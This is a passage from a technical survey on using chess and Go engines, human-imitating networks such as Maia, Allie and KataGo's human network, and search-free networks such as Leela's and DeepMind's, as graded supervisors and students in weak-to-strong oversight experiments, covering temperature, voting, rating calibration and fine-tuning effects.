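A model's rating setting is relative to the pool of games it was trained on. Lichess keeps separate ratings for each time control, and according to *Maia-2*, a player rated 1800 in rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. Maia was trained on a mix of these pools, Maia-2 only on rapid games, and Allie and Maia-3 only on blitz. A setting of 1500 therefore does not mean the same strength in all of them, and none of their settings correspond to Stockfish's UCI_Elo, whose scale comes from games between engines. Taking all the supervisors in a ladder from one model at least avoids mixing scales.

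The pool may also include engines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg considered the Lichess database almost entirely genuine, but Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that this is not true at the highest ratings. Declared engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms supplied 12% to 42% of the unfiltered data at ratings of 2800 to 2900, and 76% to 98% above 3000. A network trained on those games would partly imitate engines. Carlson removed 2,892 accounts, which had supplied more than a fifth of the raw data. Games at club level were essentially clean.

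Weak players supply far more games than strong ones, so the experimenter also has to balance the ratings. Monroe and colleagues divided the range into 22 bands and took at most 10 games per band from each block of 20,000. Without this step, the network would train mostly on games at the most common ratings and on few at the lowest and highest.

Earlier moves carry information about what a player is planning and how well they see the board. In tests with the smallest Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly by improving predictions of weak players. Extending the history to 31 positions didn't help further. Relying on history is inconvenient for labelling, however, because puzzles and artificial positions have none. Maia-2 needs only the current board, while Allie needs the complete list of moves. When history is missing, Maia-3 repeats the earliest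 position it has, and it was trained with part of the history hidden in 5% of examples to prepare it for this. Maia-3 and Allie can give the same position different labels depending on how it arose, so an experimenter should store the history with the label or leave it out everywhere.

People who are short of time make hurried moves that reveal little about their usual skill. The training data for Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 therefore excludes moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The test data for these models and for Allie also excludes the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart. Removing hurried moves makes the supervisor more consistent, but it also removes some of the worst moves that contributed to the players' ratings. The supervisor then imitates a player of that rating with enough time to think, who may be somewhat stronger than the rating implies.

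The last choice is how to turn probabilities into a move. Sampling picks each move with its predicted probability, so the supervisor in the bishop example overlooks the threat 20% of the time, as the people did. If it always takes the most probable move instead, it retreats every time and never makes that mistake. This is one reason an imitator can outplay the people it learned from. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 with sampling and at 2260 when it took the most probable move at a setting of 2500.

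For training labels, sampling a move reproduces the range of human errors more faithfully but can label the same position differently each time. Taking the top move gives the same label, and therefore the same errors, on every run. If storage allows, an experimenter can save all the move probabilities and produce either kind of label later.

### The counterpart in Go

Since July 2024, KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has had a network that imitates human players of a chosen rank. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 9 dan. The user selects a rank in a configuration file, and KataGo's release notes include an example file for 5 kyu. The network can also imitate professionals of a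 given year.

The release notes show how an early version of the network changed its predictions with rank. At 20 kyu, it predicted that Black would simply follow White's last move. At 1 dan, it predicted moves that make or spoil good local shape. At 9 dan, its top prediction was a move at a specific weak point in White's position, which analysis confirmed as one of the best moves. The notes compare such predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (in Go, reading means working out variations in one's head) and give this as the reason the network is less accurate at high dan ranks. Allie's results suggest the same limit in chess.

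KataGo normally loads the human network alongside its main one, and a supervisor's strength depends on how the configuration combines them as well as on the chosen rank. One later KataGo configuration combines the 9-dan setting with search to produce very strong, possibly slightly superhuman play that retains some human style. To imitate weak players, an experimenter should take moves from the human network alone, then run matches to place the ranks on an Elo scale.

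### Many supervisors of one strength

A model of the average 1500-rated player provides one supervisor at that level. If a student trained on its labels does badly, the cause may be the supervisor's low strength or its particular mistakes. Using several supervisors of equal strength but different habits would help to separate these causes, and models of individual players could provide them.

Earlier attempts to adapt Maia to one person needed about 5,000 of that person's games, and 99% of Lichess players have fewer. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games with Maia4All. They first adapted Maia-2 to a set of prototype players with long records, replacing the rating category with a separate vector for each player. For a new player, a second network finds a similar prototype and copies its vector as a starting point. Training on the new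 player's 20 games then adjusts only the copied vector. Accuracy in predicting the individual's moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, while adapting Maia-2 directly to 20 games produced almost no improvement.

The method improves accuracy less for elite players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted Maia-2 vectors to 16 leading players of the 20th century, starting from the category for ratings above 2000. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and it fell slightly for three of the players. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of style because it penalizes natural variation in a person's choices. They also compared the overall distribution of moves, and by that measure the fitted models were closer to their players than plain Maia-2 was.

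Carlson's Matilda is designed to keep style separate from strength. It takes the 16 most likely moves according to the medium-sized Maia-3 and, for strong players, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each. A small network then adjusts the probabilities. The individual player is represented by 32 numbers, which should mainly describe preferences because Maia-3 already accounts for rating. On blitz games by people rated above 3000, Stockfish's evaluations raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, while the player's 32 numbers added only 0.2 percentage points. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, both additions together changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Search evidence also improved predictions of strong play in Go, where Carlson used KataGo's human network instead of Maia-3.

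Personal models may capture real differences between players even when their gains in accuracy are small. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any games the eight had played against each other. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared their games with 1,609 that the real players had played against each other. Replacing the rating vector with a personal one, as Sogliuzzo and colleagues had done, mainly brought wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Adjusting the probabilities of the five most likely moves, much as Matilda does, mainly improved the match in openings. With this second method, pairing each model with its own player fitted the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible pairings.

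The second method looks more suitable for building supervisors, since it changed what the models played with little effect on how closely their results matched the real ones. But the evidence for distinct habits comes from openings, and supervisors that label middle-game positions need to differ from each other there. Hanna also used Stockfish to make bad moves less likely for every model, which would remove some of the errors an oversight experiment is meant to study. Five supervisors fitted to five people with the same blitz rating may still differ in strength, so they should play matches against each other before an experimenter treats them as one grade. Comparing their answers on the same positions then shows whether they make different mistakes.

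## Why a copy of weak players can play better than they do

A network that learned from players rated 1100 may play above that level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note in their documentation for Maia that the networks are stronger than the players they learned from. Three of the nine networks play on Lichess as bots and have their own ratings.

| Bot | Players it imitates | Rapid rating | Blitz rating |
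|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1510 | 1469 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1694 | – |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751 | 1686 |

The rapid ratings come from the Lichess profile pages of *maia1*, *maia5* and *maia9*, and the blitz ratings come from later versions of the maia1 and maia9 pages. The ratings change slightly as the bots keep playing. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives maia1 a blitz rating of 1487.

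On Lichess, the weakest Maia bot is rated more than 300 points above the middle of its band, while the strongest is rated at least about 200 points below the middle of its own. These ratings conflict with the statement by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that every Maia plays above its band. In the games that Zhang and colleagues ran to test Allie, Maia performed only about 150 points above opponents rated 1100, and its strongest network performed above its own band. The Lichess ratings and the Allie games both put the weakest network above its band, but they differ by more than 200 points on how far above. A bot's Lichess rating depends on who chooses to play it, and regular opponents can learn Maia's habits because it always plays the same move in a given position.

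### How imitation becomes a vote

With unlimited data and perfect training, a network that imitates k players who contribute equally would give each move the average of their probabilities:

p(move | position) = (1/k) × [p₁(move | position) + … + p_k(move | position)]

If the program samples its moves from these probabilities, its expected result in any position is the average of the players' expected results. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the copy cannot do better than the best player. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for players who all face the same positions. The title refers to a model outperforming every player it learned from.

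The proof no longer applies if the program always plays the most probable move. In effect, the players then vote, and the copy plays the winning move. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post about the same work, describe a complete beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players who shout suggestions. Any of them may overlook an attack on the queen, but they seldom all do, so a beginner who follows the loudest suggestion plays better than anyone in the audience.

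Most middle-game positions occur only once in the data, so the network's "vote" there has to pool the moves people played in similar positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mapped their model's internal representations and found that these separated decided games from open ones and placed very similar openings close together. They take this as a sign of such pooling.

Sampling temperature, T, sets how far the copy moves from sampling towards voting:

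p_T(move) ∝ p(move)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the program picks moves with the probabilities the network learned. Lower temperatures favour the popular moves, and near zero the program always plays the most popular one. Temperatures above 1 make rare moves more likely.

### When the vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose 50% of the players find the best move in one position, and 10% choose each of five inferior moves. In another position, 40% find the best move and 60% choose the same tempting blunder. The table gives the chance that a perfect copy plays the best move.

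| Position | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 31% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Shared blunder | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

At low temperature, the copy plays the move that the players choose most often. If each player finds the best move only half the time but their errors are scattered, the copy always finds it. It would still do so if only 30% of the players found the best move and the other 70% were spread evenly over seven alternatives, since each alternative would get only 10%. But when the players most often choose a blunder, the copy makes that blunder every time, so lowering the temperature makes it worse than the people it imitates.

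Across a mixture of these two positions, the top-move copy finds the best move more often than its players do if the players' errors are spread over different moves in more than four ninths of cases. This comparison ignores how serious each mistake is, and a copy that plays most positions well can still lose regularly by falling into one common trap.

Shared mistakes are common in real games. Anderson and colleagues show a position where the Maia networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move. Even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to recognize positions in which over 10% of players blundered, meaning that their move lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right in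 76.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The position itself evidently causes many blunders, though a blunder that 10% of players make will rarely be the most common move.

### Models trained only on weak players

To test the effect, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on Lichess games from 2023 whose players were all rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and processed games as text, one character at a time. It received only the moves and the result, without the board, rules or ratings.

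To rate the networks, the researchers first had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each network then played 100 games against each level. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, some 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first network.) The network trained on players rated up to 1500 played at about the level of its data. The tests covered temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the first two networks surpassed their training players only at low temperatures.

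The size of these gains is less certain than the effect of temperature, because the rating scale depends on the Lichess ratings of the Maia bots. If those bots are overrated by 200 points, as the Allie games suggest for the weakest, the network limited to 1300 may have gained little. The comparison between temperatures does not depend on the scale, though illegal moves may explain some of the difference. The networks applied temperature to single characters rather than whole moves, so even at temperatures near zero they did not always play the move with the most votes.

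A separate analysis directly measured the quality of moves by the network limited to 1000. For every move the network made in 100 games at low temperature, the researchers sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them.

| Temperature | Average winning chance after the move | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
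| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about 2 percentage points came mostly from a small share of positions, some of which improved by more than 5 points. In most positions, the temperature made little difference. This fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. A small average gain per move also adds up over a game of 38 moves.

### What the theory requires

According to the theory, a low temperature makes the copy better than the best player it imitates exactly when the top-move player would also be better than that player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that this condition holds in two simple cases. In one, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. In the other, several experts each play perfectly in their own kind of position and randomly everywhere else.

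With ten such specialists and 30 legal moves, one expert knows the best move and the other nine guess, so the copy gives the best move a probability of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/30, or 13%, and every other move 3%. If positions are spread evenly over the specialities, each expert finds the best move 13% of the time, while the copy finds it every time by playing its most probable move. This depends on the guesses being random. If the nine all preferred the same wrong move, the copy would play that move instead.

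The researchers suspected that the network limited to 1500 gained nothing because its players varied too little. They argued that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and measured how evenly people's choices spread over the legal moves. As they had predicted, the spread was widest in the games limited to 1000 and narrowest in those limited to 1500.

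This is weak support for the explanation. Positions that recur so often come almost entirely from openings and endgames, and a wide spread does not show that the best move is the most popular. A limit of the network itself would also explain the results, since all three networks ended up near 1500. Training a network of the same design on games without a rating limit would help to decide between the two explanations, because that network should pass 1500 comfortably if the data were the obstacle.

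In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote with facts instead of moves. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

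The paper also describes a way for a model to overcome misconceptions that most people share. If experts write mainly about what they know, most of the text on any subject comes from people who understand it, and the model can learn the right answer even though most experts would get it wrong. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate when each knew just 1% of the facts. Chess may have a mild version of this, since players choose their openings, and those who have studied a position reach it more often than those who haven't. There is less reason to expect players who understand the position to supply most of the moves in a middle game that nobody planned.

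### Temperature as a strength control

In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) measured how much the method of choosing moves matters in Go. They set KataGo's human network to three ranks and matched it against programs of about the same rank, playing 200 games for each method. They then played sets of 100 games to look for a temperature that would give an even match.

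| Rank setting | Wins with top move | Wins with sampling at T = 1 | Wins at the best temperature tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% | 51% at T = 0.83 |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% | 49% at T = 0.95 |
| 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% | 48% at T = 0.83 |

By the Elo formula, playing the top move instead of using plain sampling was worth about 430 points at 8 kyu and more than 700 at the other two ranks. The games at tuned temperatures also used a correction that made moves near the opponent's last move more likely, because human players tend to reply close by, but it had little effect on strength in most of the matches. The best temperature followed no clear pattern across the ranks, so a value tuned for one supervisor may not suit another. With 100 games, the margin of error around an even score is about 70 Elo points either way.

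Plain sampling was too weak at all three ranks, although in theory it should match the players' average. Hsueh and Ikeda point out that a real network learns people's choices imperfectly and that a single terrible move can lose a game. If imperfect training adds a 1% chance of a disastrous move on every turn, a network that makes 100 moves has a 63% chance of playing at least one. The theory covers average results in separate positions, which do not translate directly into games won.

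Temperature 1 is still the natural starting point for a supervisor meant to represent ordinary players of a given rating. At this temperature, Allie played close to the rating it was set to against weak opponents, though not against the strongest. The experimenter can lower the temperature if the supervisor loses too often to players of the intended strength and raise it if it wins too often, then confirm the result with new games. At temperatures near zero, the matches also need varied openings, or two supervisors will repeat the same game. The Maia bots on Lichess use opening books for this reason.

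Some engines have these controls built in. The engine version of Maia-3, documented in CSSLab's *Maia-3*, has a temperature setting, and at 0 it always plays its top move. It also has a TopP setting, which restricts sampling to the most probable moves that together make up a chosen share of the probability. TopP can remove very improbable moves without changing the relative probabilities of the plausible ones, which may suit a supervisor that is too weak for the reason Hsueh and Ikeda give. Johnson's *Nova* describes a different filter for a network that imitates human players. The filter randomly removes some poor moves unless the network is very confident in them. Johnson still needed thousands of games between versions of the engine to set its levels from 500 to 2500.

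Lowering the sampling temperature changes the kind of mistakes a network makes as well as their number, because it removes scattered errors and keeps the ones many players share. A network that imitates 1100-rated players and always plays its top move might therefore have the same rating as one that imitates 1400-rated players and samples its moves, but fall into beginners' traps far more consistently.

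Playing the top move also makes neighbouring supervisors more alike. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the 1100 and 1900 Maia networks chose the same top move in 65% of positions, and networks 200 points apart did so in 77% to 79%. In a Lichess post, a user who tested the Maia networks found that in most positions they either all played the correct move or all made a mistake. If players of two ratings favour the same move but the weaker ones choose it less often, the networks trained on their games can share a top move, and the difference appears only when moves are sampled.

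### A student that passes its supervisors

In these experiments, the human players are in effect the supervisors, their moves are the labels, and the network is the student. Even though nobody corrects the labels, the student can become stronger than every supervisor, which gives a positive PGR. Voting is one of the simplest explanations for a student that outperforms its supervisor, and it doesn't require the student to understand anything about the game beyond what the labels contain.

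The same explanation implies a limit on the student, because a vote can only select a move that the supervisors already favour. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions that none of their experts could answer, which required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Students can therefore go somewhat beyond a vote, but this is much harder.

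A supervisor that replaces 30% of Stockfish's moves with random legal ones still plays Stockfish's choice far more often than any other move. A student that learns these move frequencies and always plays the most frequent one would recover the full engine's choices. Its PGR would be close to 100%, although it had only filtered out noise. With Stockfish's UCI_Elo setting, a student could remove the randomness in move choice in the same way, but it would still inherit the errors of the shallow search. A supervisor with a fixed depth limit and no randomness gives the student much less to average out.

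An experimenter can estimate how much of a student's gain comes from voting by sampling many of the supervisor's answers to each test position and scoring the most common one. If the supervisor is a network, its top move gives the same result in a single run. If the student only matches this score, voting may explain all of its gain, but a higher score needs another explanation.

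## Using networks that play strongly without search

Networks that imitate people cover the lower and middle parts of a strength ladder, but the stronger player in a pair usually has to come from another source. Stockfish is strong enough, but it is an awkward student because much of its strength comes from a search procedure that training on a supervisor's labels cannot change. A network that plays well without search has all its skill in its weights, which an experimenter can train further on a supervisor's moves or scores. Each run of the network also takes the same amount of computation, however hard the position. Researchers can inspect the values it computes while choosing a move, and adding search to the same weights gives a stronger player with no further training.

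### Teaching a network to predict Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network could replace by prediction. They took 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, removed duplicate positions and used Stockfish 16 to score the rest. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves. The scoring would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

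The network reads a position as a string of 77 characters that gives the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and move counters. The researchers trained versions of it on three different targets, two of them values and the third the best move. They compared the targets using small networks of 9 million parameters, and rated the two value networks relative to the best-move network.

| Target | What the network predicts | How it chooses a move | Elo with the same games | Elo with the same number of labels |
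|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | The winning chance after a given move | Scores every legal move and plays the highest | +492 | +252 |
| State value | The winning chance in a given position | Scores the position after every legal move and plays the one that is worst for the opponent | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | Stockfish's first choice | Plays the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games supply about 30 times as many action values as best moves. When each of the three networks trained on 40 million labels, the two value targets were equally good, and both were still about 250 points ahead of the best-move target. The researchers suspect that a best-move label leaves out too much information, such as whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. If an experimenter can choose what a supervisor outputs, a student will therefore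 probably learn more from scores for every move than from the supervisor's chosen move alone.

The large networks all used action values. They output a probability for each of 128 equal bins of winning chance between 0% and 100%, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. A move with a winning chance of 63% falls in the 81st bin. Training spreads the label over the neighbouring bins along a bell curve, so a slightly wrong prediction is penalized less than a very wrong one. When the true value lies in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about half the weight and each neighbour about 23%.

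To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and computes

score(move) = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₁₂₈m₁₂₈

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i and mᵢ is the bin's midpoint. It plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the network gives one move equal probabilities of being worth 20% and 80%, and places another move firmly at 55%. The first move scores 50%, so the program plays the second.

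Puzzle accuracy fell from 83% to 50% when the networks were trained on positions as often as they occur in real games, instead of once each, because common openings then crowded out more varied positions. Two other choices mattered much less. Using anywhere from 16 to 256 bins changed puzzle accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and giving Stockfish up to ten times as long per move brought no clear improvement. The labels also have a small bias, because Stockfish kept its stored results while scoring a position's moves and so scored the later ones slightly more accurately.

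The largest network has 270 million parameters and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Memorization explains little of this result, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

### How Leela's networks learn from a search

Leela's networks have since overtaken DeepMind's. The strongest one that Monroe and colleagues tested, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and uses the same Chessformer design as Maia-3. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that BT4, a network released by the Leela project (Lc0), matches Leela-CF in every published dimension and in puzzle accuracy, and they treat the two as the same network.

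Leela-CF learned from games that an earlier network of about 100 million parameters had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. In this kind of search, each new line follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far of the lines through that move, P is the probability the network assigned to the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search first spreads over all the moves with a reasonable P and later concentrates on those with a high Q.

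Each move's share of the visits then becomes its training label. If a search visits one move 420 times, another 150 times and a third 30 times, the labels are 70%, 25% and 5%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the policy output learns to predict these shares and the value output learns to predict the final result of the game. After one run, the network's policy output therefore approximates the shares that a search took hundreds of runs to produce.

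Ruoss and colleagues expected that training on a full distribution over moves, instead of only the best one, would remove most of the disadvantage of predicting moves. Leela-CF was trained on such a distribution, in the form of visit counts, and it plays very well from its policy output alone. This is consistent with their expectation but doesn't confirm it, because Leela-CF also differs from the DeepMind networks in its design and training games.

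Playing the games takes by far the most computation in self-play training. Monroe and colleagues avoided this step by reusing games from an April 2024 run of the Leela project, which turned the task into ordinary supervised learning. A small research group could do the same, since the Monroe team's test networks, with about 4 million parameters each, trained in roughly four days on one GPU. In early experiments, the type of network that had played the games hardly mattered. The team concluded that a player's strength when using search matters far more than the design of its network.

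### Seven players on one scale

In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues published the results of a tournament between search-free players from both families, in which each pair played 200 games. They anchored the rating scale by setting DeepMind's largest network at 2299, its Lichess rating against bots. The same network reached 2895 against people on Lichess. Leela-CNN is an older, convolutional type of Leela network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares.

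| Network | Chooses by | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 9 million parameters | Value | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14 |
| Leela-CNN | Policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela-CNN | Value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| DeepMind, 136 million | Value | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 |
| DeepMind, 270 million | Value | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela-CF | Policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
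| Leela-CF | Value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |

When Leela-CF chose moves by policy, it was 75 points stronger than DeepMind's largest network and used about 1/56 of the computation. The real difference in computation is probably larger, because the figures for value players assume 20 legal moves per position, while Ruoss and colleagues put the average at about 30.

The 42-point gap between the two larger DeepMind networks is within the margin of error here. The original DeepMind tournament played twice as many games per pair and found a 40-point gap with much smaller margins of error, so the difference is probably real.

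Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling networks at this level grandmasters, though other researchers often use the word, because nobody has tested such a network against people at classical time controls. The evidence from games against people consists of blitz on Lichess and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

"Leela without search" can also mean several different players. In the DeepMind tournament, a Leela network called T82 reached 2292 by policy, almost 200 points above Leela-CNN in the table. Ruoss and colleagues described T82 as convolutional, but the T82 network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* is a 15-layer transformer, in which every square can use information from every other square. If both studies used the same network, its architecture would account for much of the difference. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) put BT4's policy nearly 300 points above that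 of the project's best convolutional network, close to the 278-point gap in the table.

### Filling in the steps between them

The simplest way to get more steps is to vary the size of the network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier report on the Chessformer design, reports ratings of 2105 for a version with 6 million parameters and 2347 for one with 243 million, both choosing moves by policy. The larger one reached 2385 when it chose by value. Each rating comes from 1,000 games against DeepMind's largest network, whose rating was again set at 2299.

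Ratings from different reports are not exactly comparable, even when they share an anchor. DeepMind's smallest network has published ratings of 2007, 2025 and 2044, all on scales that set its largest network at 2299. If two players from different reports are less than about 50 points apart, their ratings may put them in the wrong order, and they would have to play each other to settle it.

The ranking of the networks also depends on what the experimenter measures. The 6-million-parameter Chessformer was about 100 points stronger than DeepMind's smallest network in that comparison, but it solved 65.3% of the puzzles, compared with 85.5% for the DeepMind network. If the supervisor or student will label tactical positions, the DeepMind network should rank above the Chessformer.

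Changing how a network selects moves gives another step in strength without changing any weights. According to Lc0 (2024), choosing by value typically makes a network about 150 points stronger on puzzles than choosing by policy. In games, it added 72 points for Leela-CNN and 92 for Leela-CF. Ruoss and colleagues found larger gains of 126 points for T82 and 215 for AlphaZero. The two players share nearly all their weights, which rules out many possible causes of a difference between them. They may still make different kinds of errors, since the policy output learned from visit counts and the value output from game results.

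Sampling from the policy creates weaker players still. Miłosz and colleagues compared BT4 sampling at temperature 1 with BT4 at a temperature that changes with the position. They set the temperature to

T = −(w log w + d log d + l log l)

where w, d and l are the network's predicted probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. T is close to 0 when the result seems certain and about 1.1 when all three results are equally likely, so the network plays its top move in decided positions and varies its play in open ones. This rule was worth 361 points over plain sampling.

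An experimenter who trains a network can also save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network from random weights in two and a half days on eight GPUs. The self-play program received new weights every 500 training steps, for a total of about 800 versions. These will not be evenly spaced in strength, and the early ones may be smaller than the later ones because Braun enlarged the network during training. Matches between a few dozen versions would be enough to choose a series of graded strength.

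### Adding search to the same weights

Braun's final network has only 6.3 million parameters and is weaker without search than any player in the May 2026 table, though the rating scales differ. At every search budget, it played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13, which had fixed node limits and ratings from an earlier calibration.

| Searches per move | Rating from the closer match | Rating from the other match |
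|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | 1717 |
| 100 | 2456 | 2328 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 2823 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 3068 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 3247 |

One set of weights covers almost 1,600 rating points. The first 100 searches add about 800 of them, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137, so an experimenter who wants even steps should put most of the settings below 1,000 searches. The same player's rating differed by as much as 128 points depending on which of the two opponents it faced, so these figures show only roughly where to look for each step and do not replace matches within the ladder.

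Like a node limit in Stockfish, a fixed number of searches does not depend on the computer's speed. At the largest budget, Braun ran up to 16 searches at once. This saves time but changes the player slightly, because each search chooses its line before the others finish.

Search can also take no longer than choosing by value. In the DeepMind timings, T82 took about 4 milliseconds to choose a move by policy. Scoring the legal moves one at a time took 117 milliseconds and a search of 400 steps took 116, but the player with search was 440 points stronger. Evaluating the legal moves together as a batch would probably make value selection much faster. If the experiment doesn't require a player without search, a short search is the better use of the time.

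Rating gaps measured without search do not carry over to players that use it. Leela-CF beat Leela-CNN by 278 points when both chose moves by policy and by 298 when both chose by value. In the full Leela engine, it led by only 105 to 112 points, depending on the time control. Search apparently corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. Still, 100 points is a large gain for a top engine, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish. At full strength with search, Leela and Stockfish had ratings of 3444 and 3652 on a public engine list in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Those ratings come from a different pool than all those above.

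### What further training does to a strong network

A student has to keep its general playing ability while it learns from new labels, and this is harder than it sounds. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues published a study in which they trained BT4 further in two ways. Their main aim was to make it better at playing without search, since it had learned from a player that searched. They had it play 1,024 games against itself at a time, choosing every move from a single run of the network. After each move they compared the network's expected score before and after it:

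A = (1 − v_after) − v_before

Both values are expected scores, from 0 to 1, for the player about to move, so 1 − v_after is the expected score of the player who has just moved. If a move raises that player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.60, A is +0.10. Training makes a move more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

On its own, this rule narrowed the network's play so much that after 2,000 training steps, one sequence of opening moves had 99.9% of the probability. The researchers therefore preferred a method that also penalized dropping any move the original BT4 had rated as promising. For comparison, they trained BT4 directly on the solutions to Lichess puzzles for the same number of steps, excluding the test puzzles.

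| Version of BT4 | 100,000 mixed puzzles | 20,000 hard puzzles | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 ± 8 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 ± 9 |

Self-play made the network a little better at puzzles without making it a weaker player. It may have become slightly stronger, but the researchers ran each setting only once and picked the best of many, so the 12-point gain could be partly luck. The network trained on puzzles improved about three times as much on the mixed set but became a far worse player, winning 169 of its 1,000 games against the original, drawing 101 and losing 730.

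This comparison matters for oversight experiments because they usually train a student this way, on labels for a fixed set of positions that somebody else chose. Here the student lost 250 points even though the labels were correct. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the training positions and those the network reaches in its own games. Another possible cause is that every puzzle contains a strong move, so the network may have learned to look for one in positions where none exists. The study did not test these explanations separately.

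Measuring only accuracy on similar positions would have made this training look successful. Playing matches before and after training would catch the problem, and taking the labelled positions from ordinary games should make it less likely. Accuracy and match results also diverged in other runs. After the researchers pushed one network towards spreading its probability over all legal moves, it still solved 83% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original.

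The study also found that a short period of training promoted some moves that the network already ranked near the top, but none to which it had given a very low probability. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. In 71% of those, the right move was its second choice, and self-play with the penalty fixed 29% of these near misses. It fixed none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

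This suggests a way to test Burns and colleagues' concern that weak labels may only bring out an ability the student already has. Before training, the experimenter can record the probability the student gives to the right move in every test position. If all the improvement comes from positions where that probability was already high, the supervisor has mostly reordered the student's own top choices. Gains in positions where the right move started below 5% would be much stronger evidence that the student had learned something new.

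### Reading the internal states

Like Maia-3, Leela's transformer networks have one token for each square, so researchers can trace much of what happens inside them to particular squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks BT4's computation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing. Features from one part of the network averaged 4.15, features from its attention layers 3.73, and individual neurons 2.05.

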